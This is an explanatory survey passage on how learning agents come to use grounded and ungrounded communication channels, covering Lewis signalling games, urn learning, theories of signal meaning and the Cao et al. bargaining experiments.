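# Grounded and ungrounded communication channels in multi-agent learning

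## What does it mean for a communication channel to be grounded?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn at the same time, by trial and error, how to act in a shared environment. Designers often give these programs a communication channel, which lets one program add a signal to what another observes. A channel is *grounded* if the rules, the payoffs, a piece of evidence, or a language both sides already know determines in advance how each message relates to the task. On an *ungrounded* channel, messages are symbols that mean nothing until the programs learn a use for them. In *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) argue for studying how such symbols come into use, because the process may shed light on how human language evolved and because programs that can work out a way to communicate should be more useful to each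 other and to people.

### Agents, rewards and training runs

An *agent* is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose them, now usually a neural network. As it acts, the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures success at the task. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy to raise the agent's expected total reward, without showing the agent what it should have done. In one common method, the update makes an action more likely if a positive reward followed it and less likely otherwise.

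Agents that learn together face difficulties that a lone learner does not. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) lists among them partial observability, which means that each agent may see only a small part of the environment. This is the usual reason for adding a channel, since an agent that sees everything its partner sees has little to learn from its partner's messages, except perhaps what the partner plans to do. Each agent must also adapt to a partner whose behavior changes as it learns. The agents' rewards may coincide, conflict, or do some of both.

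A *training run* takes a network with random initial settings and trains it over many games. Researchers often call a run a *seed*, after the number that fixes its random choices. Two runs of the same program with different seeds can learn different behaviour, and with communication they often do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the smallest example. A sender sees whether the world is in state A or state B, each with probability one half, and a receiver must choose the action that matches. Both earn 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With no channel, the receiver guesses and each earns 0.5 on average. With two symbols, the sender can use the first for A and the second for B, and both earn 1. The reverse assignment earns the same, so the task gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

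Suppose one run settles on the first assignment and another run on the reverse. Each agent scores 1 in *self-play*, where it is tested with the partner it trained with. It scores 0 in *cross-play*, where it is tested with a partner from the other run, because the receiver picks the wrong action every time. If runs settle on each assignment equally often, the average cross-play score is 0.5, the same as if the receiver guessed. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) describes the standard way to measure this over many seeds. Researchers pair every trained policy with every other, average the scores of the original and mixed pairs separately, and take the difference. A large gap means that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions formed in training.

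### One bargainer, two channels

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) shows the contrast between the two kinds of channel in a bargaining game for learning agents. Two agents must divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with at most five of each. Each agent assigns each type of item a value from 0 to 10 per item, and cannot see the other's values. They take turns making proposals. Either agent can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal, and the pool is then divided as proposed. If they run out of turns, both get nothing.

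In one recorded game, the pool held four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. The first agent valued these items at 1, 7 and 9 points each, and the second valued them at 7, 0 and 10. The first agent opened by proposing to keep all the cherries and the strawberry. This split would have given it 44 points and left the second agent four peppers, worth 28. On the proposal channel, the second agent would have received this proposal unchanged and could have calculated how many points it would get by accepting.

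For this game, however, the researchers had closed the proposal channel and left open one that carried strings of arbitrary symbols. The second agent received "3 3 3 3 3 3" but could not see the first agent's proposal, which would still take effect if accepted. It replied "6 6 6 4 7 4" and made a hidden proposal claiming the peppers and the strawberry. The first agent then sent "3 3 3 3 3 3" again, though its own hidden proposal no longer claimed the strawberry. The same string had accompanied two different offers, and no rule of the game prevented that. In this experiment, whether agents learn to make such strings informative depends on whether they share a reward.

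### Four ways to tie a message to a task

A proposal gets its meaning from payoffs. It is a move in the game, and it means whatever happens if the other side accepts. In another of the recorded games, an agent opened by asking for four strawberries from a pool that contained one. Accepting that invalid request would have left both agents with zero, whatever the sender had intended. The agents still have to learn how to bargain, but they need not learn what an offer is. Payoffs also constrain the meaning of costly signals, though more loosely. If sending a message uses up something that some senders can spare more easily than others, such as bandwidth or a turn that could have gone to useful work, a listener can infer something about the sender from its choice to send the message. That use of resources limits who would want to send the message but does not determine what the message is about.

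The rules can also guarantee that a message is true. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, and the rules forbid false hints about other players' hands.

A third way to ground a channel is to pass on evidence, such as an unaltered camera image, that the state of the world produced. Justus (2026), in *Grounded Communication Policies in Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observes that most multi-agent learning systems with communication do something close to this, sending encoded observations or the network's internal memory to widen the partner's view. If a network has learned its own encoding, the message still depends on the state, but the listener has to learn how to read it, and a listener from another training run probably could not. Such systems therefore sit between grounded and ungrounded channels. Lazaridou and Baroni point out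 that when messages are continuous vectors, training can pass error signals from the listener back into the speaker, so the two agents amount to one larger network with access to each other's internal states. Discrete symbols block these error signals, so each agent has only the reward to learn from and must treat the other as part of its environment.

The last way to ground a channel is to use a language that both sides already know. Sometimes a programmer writes the language in by hand. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes SHRDLU, a 1968 program that obeyed English commands about toy blocks because its code fixed which virtual objects and actions the words referred to. Two people who speak English, or two agents built from language models, need no hand-written rules for the particular game, and they can understand a sentence that is new to both of them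 the first time it is used.

### Cheap talk

That last case shows why *cheap talk* is not another name for an ungrounded channel. The term comes from economics. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable" messages that may affect what the listener believes. Farrell used the same three adjectives earlier in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987), a study of firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. The definition covers messages with or without a prior meaning, so both English conversation and a string of 3s can be cheap talk.

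For learning agents, the definition requires an environment in which messages carry no penalty for any agent and do not change the state of the world (*In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models*, 2025). Garrido-Merchán points out that no part of the reward depends on the message itself, so the speaker can learn to send better messages only through what the listener does in response.

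Costless messages can still be effective. Farrell and Rabin imagine a firm, Rayco, that must place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco does not. If a high-ability Sally gets 2 from the demanding job and nothing from the other, while a low-ability Sally gets 1 from the undemanding job and nothing from the demanding one, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can ask her. If a low-ability Sally instead also gets 2 from the demanding job, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and Rayco learns nothing from her claim. The sentence "my ability is high" means the same thing in both cases, but Rayco has reason to believe it only in the first.

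We can distinguish three properties of a message. It has *reference* if both sides know in advance what it is about. It carries *commitment* if sending it restricts what the sender can do afterwards. It has *verifiability* if the listener can check it or has a reason other than the sender's good will to believe it.

| Message | Reference | Commitment | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer that the rules enforce | Yes | Yes | For the terms offered, but not for the sender's private values |
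| Hint that the rules require to be true | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unaltered sensor reading | Yes | No | Yes, if the listener knows that the sender could not alter it |
| Report under a reporting policy announced in advance | Yes | To the policy | No, any single report may be false |
| Natural-language talk before a free decision | Yes | No | No |
| Arbitrary symbols before training | No | No | No |

A sender who is bound to a reporting policy need not be truthful. Garrido-Merchán gives a standard example in which a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor, who wants convictions, commits in advance to an investigation that reports every guilty defendant as guilty, along with three in seven of the innocent. Since three sevenths of 70 per cent is 30 per cent, half of the defendants reported as guilty are guilty, which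 is just enough for the judge to convict them. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of all defendants, compared with 30 per cent if the investigation made no errors. The judge acts on the reports because the prosecutor cannot depart from the policy, even though half of the guilty reports are false.

Natural-language cheap talk has reference but neither of the other properties. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of language-model agents share a stock of resources and have private projects that need them. Each agent can send up to five messages, then both buy at the same time. If together they try to buy more than the stock contains, neither earns anything. An agent can promise to leave the stone for its partner and then buy it anyway. The partner understands the promise but cannot enforce it, and learns of the breach only after the purchases.

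The proposal channel and the symbol channel in the bargaining experiment differ in reference, commitment and verifiability. If agents bargain well with proposals and badly with symbols, we cannot tell from the comparison alone whether the symbols failed because they lacked meaning or because they lacked credibility. Testing a non-binding channel in plain language would come closer to separating the two explanations.

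### Other senses of "grounding"

Cao and colleagues describe their proposal channel as grounded in the game's action space, and "grounded channel" below means a channel whose messages are tied to the game in this way. Neighbouring fields commonly use "grounded" in two older senses, and papers on learned communication sometimes switch between them without saying so.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) considers meaning inside a single system. He asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more symbols and never to a horse or a stone. Harnad argues that a computer that manipulates symbols by their shapes is in the same position, and that its symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them. He proposes building symbols up from two kinds of sensory representation: copies of the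 shapes that objects cast on the senses, and learned detectors for the features that distinguish, say, horses from donkeys. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one internal representation to another and doesn't explain how the sensory ones come to be about the world.

A channel can be tied to a game and still leave Harnad's question open. In a bargaining game, the program treats the 5 in a proposal as five units, and the agents' rewards depend on that number. But only the human reader interprets those units as cherries.

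The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan describe grounding as something people do together in conversation (*Grounding in Communication*, 1991). In their account, speakers work towards a mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, and what they establish becomes part of their common ground. In one recorded exchange they discuss, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he confirms, and only then does she answer no. A shared language makes grounding easier but does not guarantee it, since the man used ordinary English and still had not succeeded in asking his question until she had checked his words.

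Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, found that researchers in language processing had come to use "grounding" more loosely, for any linking of text to data or images. They distinguish static grounding, where the common ground is given at the outset, as when a program looks up the weather in a database that everyone accepts, from dynamic grounding, where the parties build it through questions and corrections. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five senses of the term. It can cause confusion within multi-agent learning too. The "grounded communication policies" that Justus proposes are networks that learn, over several exchanges, to bring agents' beliefs into agreement. If one agent perceived only colour and another only shape, for example, they would have to establish that they meant the same object. If their messages began as meaningless symbols, the channel would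 be ungrounded in the game sense, even though its purpose is grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense.

Harnad's problem comes up when researchers try to work out what the symbols in a learned code refer to, since two agents can succeed at a task using signals that don't correspond to any object a person would name. Clark and Brennan's problem matters most for agents built from language models, which start with a shared vocabulary but can still lose track of what they have agreed on.

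## How can a signal with no prior meaning acquire one?

Two agents with an ungrounded channel cannot decide how to use its symbols by discussing them, because they would already need a shared language. Human language raises the same difficulty, since if words get their meaning by agreement, people must have had some earlier way to agree. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis used a simple game to show how players could settle on a shared use of signals without agreeing beforehand. The sender and receiver in Garrido-Merchán's example were playing the smallest version of this game.

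### Sixteen ways to play

The two equally likely states are 1 and 2, the signals are A and B, and the receiver's acts are 1 and 2. As before, both players earn 1 if the act matches the state, and 0 otherwise.

A *pure strategy* is a plan with no random choices. Each player has four, so there are sixteen pairs. The table gives the average payoff for each pair.

| Sender's strategy | Receiver: 1 after A, 2 after B | Receiver: 2 after A, 1 after B | Receiver: always act 1 | Receiver: always act 2 |
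|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in state 1, B in state 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B in state 1, A in state 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two pairs that earn 1 are perfect codes, which Lewis called *signalling systems*. In the two pairs that earn 0, the sender's signals distinguish the states just as well, but the receiver reads them the wrong way round. The other twelve pairs do no better than guessing.

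Four of those twelve are babbling outcomes, in which the sender always sends the same signal and the receiver always does the same act. They are also *equilibria*, meaning that neither player can earn more by changing strategy alone. If the receiver always does act 1, a sender who starts to distinguish the states still earns 0.5. If the sender always sends A, a receiver who starts to pay attention learns nothing about the state. Babbling can also be random, with each player flipping their own coin to choose the signal or the act. Departing alone from a perfect code lowers a player's payoff, but departing alone from babbling leaves it unchanged, which is one reason neural networks can get stuck babbling.

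In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) attributes the tie between the two perfect codes to a symmetry, since swapping A and B in both players' strategies turns one code into the other without changing any payoff. Lewis assumed rational players who know the game and know that they both know it, and who might notice something that makes one code stand out, such as a signal that resembles what it stands for. Skyrms asks what happens when no code stands out and the players are not especially rational.

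### Learning with urns

To find out, Skyrms gives the players a learning rule from psychology. Under Richard Herrnstein's matching law, an individual chooses each action with probability proportional to the rewards that action has brought so far. Alvin Roth and Ido Erev later used this rule to model how people learn to play games.

We can picture the rule with urns. The sender has one urn for each state, containing balls marked A or B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, containing balls marked 1 or 2. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. In each round, the sender draws a ball at random from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver draws a ball at random from the urn for that signal and does the act marked on it. Both put their balls back. If the act matched the state, each player also adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew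 from. If not, the urns stay as they were.

Suppose the first four rounds go as follows. The middle columns give the contents of the sender's urns after each round.

| Round | State | Signal | Act | A balls, state 1 | B balls, state 1 | A balls, state 2 | B balls, state 2 | Chance of success in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 1 | A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 51.4% |
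| 2 | 2 | A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 51.4% |
| 3 | 2 | B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 55.6% |
| 4 | 1 | A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 58.7% |

The receiver's urns have no separate columns because their counts match the sender's. Whenever the sender adds an A ball to its urn for state 1, the receiver adds a 1 ball to its urn for signal A, and the same holds for the other states and signals.

The success in round 1 is luck, since the sender had an even chance of sending A and the receiver had an even chance of answering with act 1. Each of these choices now has a probability of 2/3. The success also affects state 2, which has not yet come up. In state 2, the sender is still equally likely to send A or B, but the receiver would now answer A with the correct act only 1/3 of the time, compared with 1/2 for B. The probability of a success in state 2 is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 using B and 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 using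 A. Since only successes add balls, B is now more likely than A to become the signal for state 2.

The gain in overall success is tiny at first, because the agents now succeed 61 per cent of the time in state 1 but only 42 per cent in state 2. This imbalance causes some failures, including the one in round 2. In round 3, B has its first success in state 2, and from then on the two halves of the code reinforce each other. Each new ball changes the odds less as an urn fills up, so luck matters most early on.

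The agents do not need to understand this process. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) point out in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that players who learn this way may not even know they are playing a communication game. Each agent remembers only which choices have brought rewards.

### The proof for two equally likely states

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* (2009) that urn learning in this game leads to a perfect code with probability 1. The share of successful rounds approaches 100 per cent as play continues. If every urn starts with one ball of each kind, the two codes are equally likely. Unequal starting contents change those odds, but the agents still reach one code or the other.

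Their proof tracks a single quantity, calculated from the four counts in the table as shares of the sender's total. It is the share for A in state 1 times the share for B in state 2, minus the product of the other two shares. The quantity is 0 whenever the sender uses the signals in the same proportions in both states, which is babbling. It is 1/4 at one perfect code and −1/4 at the other. At 0, the learning rule does not change the shares on average. The quantity tends to rise when it is above 0 and fall when it is below 0.

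Babbling is therefore an unstable equilibrium, and a random success is enough to push the agents away from it. In the example, the quantity starts at 0 and rises to 2/25 − 1/25 = 0.04 after the first success. Later luck could still reverse this, but on average the agents now tend towards using A for state 1.

The theorem describes the long run and does not specify how many rounds the agents need. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran the game 1,000 times for a million rounds each. The success rate was typically above 99.9 per cent. Three runs were still below 80 per cent at the end, though these also approached a perfect code when Barrett continued them.

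### More states and unequal probabilities

With more than two states, urn learning sometimes never reaches a perfect code. Barrett tested cases with equal numbers of states, signals and acts, and found that 9.6 per cent of runs failed to reach a perfect code with three states, 21.9 per cent with four and 59.4 per cent with eight. Every run did better than chance, and most of the failed eight-state runs communicated successfully at least 75 per cent of the time.

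In one failed three-state run, the sender used two signals for state A, sending one 56 per cent of the time and the other 44 per cent. It used the remaining signal for both state B and state C. The receiver responded to that signal with act B 62 per cent of the time and act C 38 per cent. The agents always succeeded in state A and succeeded about half the time in the other two, for an overall success rate of two thirds. Game theorists call such a code *partial pooling*.

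A better code exists, but the sender and receiver would have to change at the same time to reach it. In *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, Barrett and Zollman (2008) work through a version in which the receiver splits its answers evenly between the two states that share a signal. If only the sender changes, and starts using a different signal for each state, the receiver still interprets two of the signals as the same state. The agents then always fail in one state, and their average success falls from two thirds to one half.

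Longer training does not seem to solve the problem. In Barrett's tests with four states, 21.9 per cent of runs failed after a million rounds and 19 per cent after a hundred million, although the longer test had only 100 runs. Hu and colleagues proved that the expected payoff converges with any number of equally likely states, and that learning has a positive probability of converging to partial codes of this kind.

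Unequal probabilities make matters worse. Barrett ran 100 games with three states for each of these distributions.

| Probabilities of the three states | Runs that approached a perfect code | Success rate in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 92 | 2/3 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69 | 0.7 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42 | 0.75 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12 | 0.8 in 80 runs, 0.6 in 8 runs |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 in 63 runs, 0.8 in 37 runs |

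In the last row, 37 runs earned only what the receiver could have earned by ignoring the signals and always choosing the act for the most common state. Barrett and Zollman suggest that the agents succeed so often in the common state that they come to use several signals for it, and that this habit persists because the rule does not penalize failure.

Models of evolution show a similar pattern, though they describe populations in which strategies with higher payoffs spread, instead of two individuals who learn. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) reports that with two equally likely states, almost every starting population evolves a perfect code. With unequal states, some populations end up with receivers who always choose the act for the likelier state. Skyrms explains why in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a later chapter of the same book, using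 an example in which one state occurs 90 per cent of the time. Receivers who ignore signals earn 0.9. If half the senders always send A and half always send B, a receiver who begins to act on the signals earns only 0.5. A little random mutation lets the code evolve, but only if the likelier state has a probability below about 0.78. Skyrms had once called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty", but wrote after these results that he had been wrong.

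Whether signals acquire meaning depends on the learning rule as well as the game. When Barrett had agents add one ball for a success and remove one for a failure, the share of successful runs with four states rose from 78.1 to 99.2 per cent. With eight states that penalty was too harsh, and most runs ended below 75 per cent success. Adding two balls for a success and removing one for a failure worked much better. Spare signals also helped, with one extra signal cutting the failure rate for three states from 12 to 1.5 per cent.

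*The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021) analyses a rule that people appear to use in experiments. A player keeps its current choice for a given state or signal until that choice has failed a set number of times in a row, then switches to another. The paper proves that this rule leads to a perfect code with probability 1 whenever the numbers of states, signals and acts are equal, except in the two-state game where both players switch after a single failure, because they can keep failing and switching at the same time. Partial codes are therefore avoidable, and arise when agents keep reinforcing habits that work some of the time.

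### How much information a signal carries

Skyrms measures a signal's information about a state by how much the signal changes that state's probability. The measure is log₂ of the ratio of the state's probability given the signal to its probability without the signal. The signal's *informational content* is the list of these numbers, one for each state.

In a perfect code, signal A raises the probability of state 1 from 0.5 to 1, so it carries log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit about that state. It lowers the probability of state 2 to 0, for which the formula gives minus infinity, meaning that the signal rules the state out. Under babbling, the signal leaves both probabilities at 0.5, so it carries log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0 bits about either state.

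After round 4, the urns give a partly learned code. The sender sends A three times in four in state 1 and one time in three in state 2. A receiver who knew these probabilities and saw A should give state 1 a probability of (3/4) ÷ (3/4 + 1/3) = 9/13, or about 69 per cent. The content of A is therefore about +0.47 bits for state 1 and −0.70 for state 2. A already favours state 1 but doesn't rule out state 2. The average of the two numbers, weighted by the probability of each state given A, is about 0.11 bits, compared with 1 bit in a perfect code.

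Skyrms applies the same idea to acts, so a signal can carry information about what the receiver will do as well as what the sender has seen.

### Is information enough for meaning?

Skyrms holds that signals can acquire meaning through learning and evolution alone, without any prior thoughts or intentions for them to express. He treats a signal's informational content as a more general form of what philosophers call a proposition. If a signal rules out every state but one, its content is that the remaining state is the actual one.

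The pairs that earn 0 are a problem for this view. Their sender distinguishes the states perfectly and their receiver always responds to a given signal in the same way, so both kinds of information are at their maximum, yet the agents fail every time. Skyrms accepts that successful transmission takes more than a quantity of information, and adds the condition that the receiver must act as it would have if it had seen the state directly.

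If a signal's content is whatever it makes probable, it is unclear what would make a signal false, since a misleading one is only weak evidence. The philosopher Ruth Millikan instead defines a signal's content as the condition in which the response of the agent that uses it has proved useful, and so has kept the practice going. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) illustrates this with vervet monkeys. One monkey calls when it sees a snake, and the others run for the trees. Running has helped when a snake was present, so the call means "snake", even if most calls are false alarms.

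Shea and colleagues turn the idea into a calculation of what they call *functional content*. A signal has it only if selection or learning keeps the agents at an equilibrium and the receiver responds differently to at least one other signal. For each state in which the sender sends the signal, they calculate how much higher the agents' payoff is than if the receiver ignored all signals and made the best fixed choice. They weight each gain by the probability of that state given the signal, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

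The failed three-state run shows how the two measures can differ. The shared signal makes states B and C equally probable, so its informational content favours neither. But the receiver responds with act B 62 per cent of the time and act C 38 per cent of the time, which are 29 and 5 points above the one-third success rate it could get by ignoring signals. The signal's functional content is therefore about 86 per cent state B and 14 per cent state C. The signal stays in use mostly because the agents succeed with state B.

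A false signal can also have a definite functional content. Shea and colleagues describe a mating game in which high-quality males always send a certain signal and low-quality males sometimes do, so that a female who receives it is equally likely to be facing either kind. The signal persists only because females gain by accepting high-quality males, so its functional content is "high quality", and it is false when a low-quality male sends it. Skyrms would say that the signal then carries misinformation, because it raises the probability of something untrue. Shea and colleagues reply that this standard would also make the shared signal in a partial code misleading, even though that signal only leaves open which of two states holds.

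A signal can carry information about the state without affecting what the receiver does. This happens when the sender uses A for state 1 and B for state 2, but the receiver always does act 1. The table compares this case with others from the two-state game.

| Case | Skyrms's information in A about the state | Functional content of A |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect code | +1 bit for state 1, state 2 ruled out | State 1 |
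| Receiver ignores the signal | The same | None |
| Receiver reads the signal backwards | The same | None |
| Half-learned code after round 4 | +0.47 for state 1, −0.70 for state 2 | None |
| Babbling | 0 for both states | None |

By Skyrms's measure, a signal A that the receiver ignores carries as much information about the state as it does in a perfect code, but none about the receiver's act. An observer could still learn the state from it. On the functional account, A has no content, because the receiver does act 1 after every signal. A functional theory that didn't require a signal to affect the receiver's act might wrongly give A the meaning "state 1", since act 1 pays off when the sender sends A.

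The functional account better explains whether a symbol has acquired a meaning for the two agents who use it, since an ignored signal plays no part in what they achieve. However, it handles half-learned codes poorly. After round 4 the agents are already doing better than chance because of their signals, yet the definition assigns no content until they reach an equilibrium. In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium where different states get different signals. By that definition, A already means state 1 after round 4. Shea and colleagues themselves treat information and function as two useful kinds of content. We need both to describe a learning system, because the agents' signals must carry some information before the receiver can learn a use for them.

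### From urns to neural networks

Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni adapted Lewis's game to neural networks in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2017). In their referential game, the sender sees two photographs of different kinds of object, knows which one is the target, and sends a single symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver sees the same photographs and the symbol, and must pick the target. Both networks earn a reward if the receiver picks correctly. They learned to succeed almost every time, although no one had given the symbols a meaning.

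As with the urns, a choice becomes more likely after it earns a reward. But each urn stores experience with only one state, so a player facing a new state has no experience to guide its choice. A network uses the same weights for every image, so a reward for one image also changes which symbol the sender is likely to choose for others. This lets the sender use a few symbols for many images, including new ones, but it also means that no list of states shows what each symbol stands for.

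## Can agents with conflicting interests use an ungrounded channel?

In Lewis's game and in referential games, the sender and receiver earn the same reward, so neither can gain by misleading the other. In bargaining, a buyer and a seller may both want a deal, but each does better if the other misjudges how much they want it. Cao and colleagues used the bargaining game with peppers, cherries and strawberries to test whether agents with conflicting interests could learn to make use of meaningless symbols. Agents learned to do so when they shared a reward but not when they were selfish, and the researchers took this as a sign that "cooperation is necessary for language to emerge". Economic theory and a later attempt to repeat the experiment both suggest that the agents' interests need only overlap enough for each of them to gain from communicating.

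### Selfish and prosocial bargainers

Each game starts with a random pool of items and random private values, and agent A always moves first. If the symbol channel is open, an agent can send a string of up to six symbols from a vocabulary of 11 on each turn. The limit on turns varies at random between four and ten. With a fixed limit of ten, agent A could wait until its last turn and make a lopsided offer, and agent B had to accept it or get nothing.

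The researchers compared four settings: proposals only, symbols only, both channels, and no channel. When the proposal channel was closed, agents had to accept or refuse offers they could not see.

A *selfish* agent earned the value of the items it received, while a *prosocial* agent earned the sum of both agents' values. The researchers trained 20 pairs of agents from different seeds for each combination of reward and channel.

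They scored each pair by its joint reward as a share of the maximum, which the agents reach when every item goes to whoever values it more. In the recorded game with the strings of 3s, the maximum was 73 points. Agent A's first proposal would have given the pair 72 points, and its second all 73. The table shows the average scores.

| Agents | Proposals only | Symbols only | Both channels | No channel |
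|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Agents can score well on this scale without any bargaining. A value drawn evenly from 0 to 10 averages 5, and the larger of two such values averages about 6.8. If one agent takes everything, the pair should score about 5/6.8, or 0.73. The selfish agents scored close to that, with 0.75 using symbols and 0.77 with no channel. Agents that cooperate without communicating do better. If agent A keeps only the items it values at 5 or more and leaves the rest to the other agent, the pair should score about 0.93, close to the 0.95 of prosocial agents with no channel.

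Selfish agents did bargain when they could exchange proposals. In the game that opened with a request for four strawberries, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued each pepper at 8 points, each cherry at 7 and the strawberry at 1, while agent B valued them at 8, 3 and 2. Agent B first asked for four peppers and two cherries, then reduced its claim to four peppers and one cherry, and the transcript ends there. That split would give agent A 37 points and agent B 35, out of a possible combined total of 77.

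When the selfish agents could exchange only symbols, one of them took all the items, and which one did so was random. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, whatever the pool contained.

For prosocial agents, symbols closed most of the gap between the score with no channel and a perfect score. Adding the proposal channel lowered the score to 0.92. The researchers suspect that the agents relied on proposals, which already had a meaning, and never learned to use the symbols properly. When the games ran for a full ten turns, prosocial agents with only proposals scored 0.96, against 0.85 with no channel. These agents seemed to be using their offers as signals, as bridge players use bids.

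In the ten-turn games, selfish agents scored 0.74 with symbols and only 0.23 with no channel, a gap that is harder to explain and that the researchers do not discuss. It does not necessarily mean that the symbols carried information, since 0.74 is again about what a pair earns when one agent takes everything. The silent pairs used 7.9 turns on average, so many of them may have run out of time without a deal.

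### What the symbols carried

To find out what the strings meant, Cao and colleagues used *probe classifiers*, which are separate networks trained afterwards to predict hidden information by reading the messages. The probes received the item pool and the full exchange of symbols, and predicted each agent's private values and the accepted proposal. If a probe does better than one that sees no messages, the messages must contain information about what it predicts.

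| What the probe predicted | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents | Probe given only zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's values | 21% | 26% | 20% |
| Agent B's values | 25% | 81% | 20% |
| The accepted proposal | 94% | 80% | 17% |
| The accepted proposal, from the pool alone | 94% | 57% | – |

In the prosocial pair, agent B's strings revealed its values, and agent A, whose own strings carried almost no information, compared those values with its own and made the proposal. This fits the recorded game, where agent A sent the same string of 3s twice while its hidden offer changed after agent B's reply. The probe's 94 per cent score for selfish agents isn't evidence that their messages carried information, because the probe did just as well without them. Selfish agents almost always proposed to keep the whole pool, so anyone who knew the pool could guess the proposal.

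A probe shows only that the information is in the message. Testing whether the listener uses it calls for changing the message and observing what the listener does. Here, the higher joint score suggests that agent A did use it.

The researchers then trained one fixed agent with a community of ten partners, of whom either one or five were prosocial and the rest selfish. Each batch of games paired the fixed agent with a random partner, whose identity it could tell in only some versions. Selfish fixed agents learned to exploit the prosocial partners. With symbols only, the selfish agents earned between 97 and 100 per cent of what they could have earned.

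Prosocial fixed agents clearly beat the no-channel score of 0.95 in only one version. That version had five prosocial partners, a symbol channel and no way to identify partners, and the score was 0.98. The researchers suspect that agents with name tags learned to identify the selfish partners by name and stopped attending to the strings.

Even in the successful community, the partners did not share a code. The researchers ranked pairs of adjacent symbols by how often each partner used them, then compared the rankings. The correlations between partners ranged from −0.23 to 0.27, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The fixed agent still coped with all five partners without knowing which one it was talking to. Perhaps it learned several codes that rarely clashed, but the frequency counts cannot confirm or rule this out because they do not show what each partner used a symbol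 for.

### What the comparison leaves open

Selfish agents bargained successfully using proposals but not using symbols. The symbols' lack of prior meaning is only one possible reason, since the proposals were also binding and could be checked.

The two channels also differ in capacity. A proposal consists of three numbers from 0 to 5, so there are 216 possible proposals. An agent's values can take 1,330 combinations, so a single proposal can't fully specify them. A string of six symbols can take more than 1.7 million forms. This difference may be why prosocial agents did better with symbols than with proposals, but it cannot explain why selfish agents did worse.

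Isolating reference would take at least two more settings. In one, agents would send non-binding proposals as plain numbers. In the other, they would make binding offers using arbitrary symbols, and would have to learn which symbol stood for which split. Economists already run experiments that separate factors in this way. In one presented by Frechette (2017), a sender knows whether a ball is red or blue and a receiver has to guess. To vary verifiability, the experimenter either lets the sender send any message or allows it only to name the true colour or stay silent. The sender also shows the receiver a reporting plan before learning the colour, and may secretly revise the plan afterwards. The message follows the original plan with a fixed probability, which the experimenter sets to vary commitment. Cheap talk is the case in which the sender can send any message and the original plan never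 applies.

Agents can also use plain language to refer to things without committing to anything. Yao and colleagues found that talking raised the joint efficiency of language-model bargainers from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent when their goals conflicted most.

The experiments by Cao and colleagues also do not prove that cooperation is necessary, because only one kind of selfish learner failed in them. An agent's reward in their formula is α times its own earnings plus β times the other agent's, and they tested only β = 0 and β = 1. They used one learning method, and their agents had no memory of earlier games. Cao and colleagues themselves suggest that selfish agents might learn to talk if they met repeatedly and could punish a partner whose words and offers did not match.

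### How much conflict cheap talk can survive

To support their claim, Cao and colleagues cite the standard economic model of cheap talk, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). They write that "no communication is to be expected" once the agents' interests "diverge by a finite amount". In the model itself, however, communication gets coarser as interests diverge and stops only beyond a threshold.

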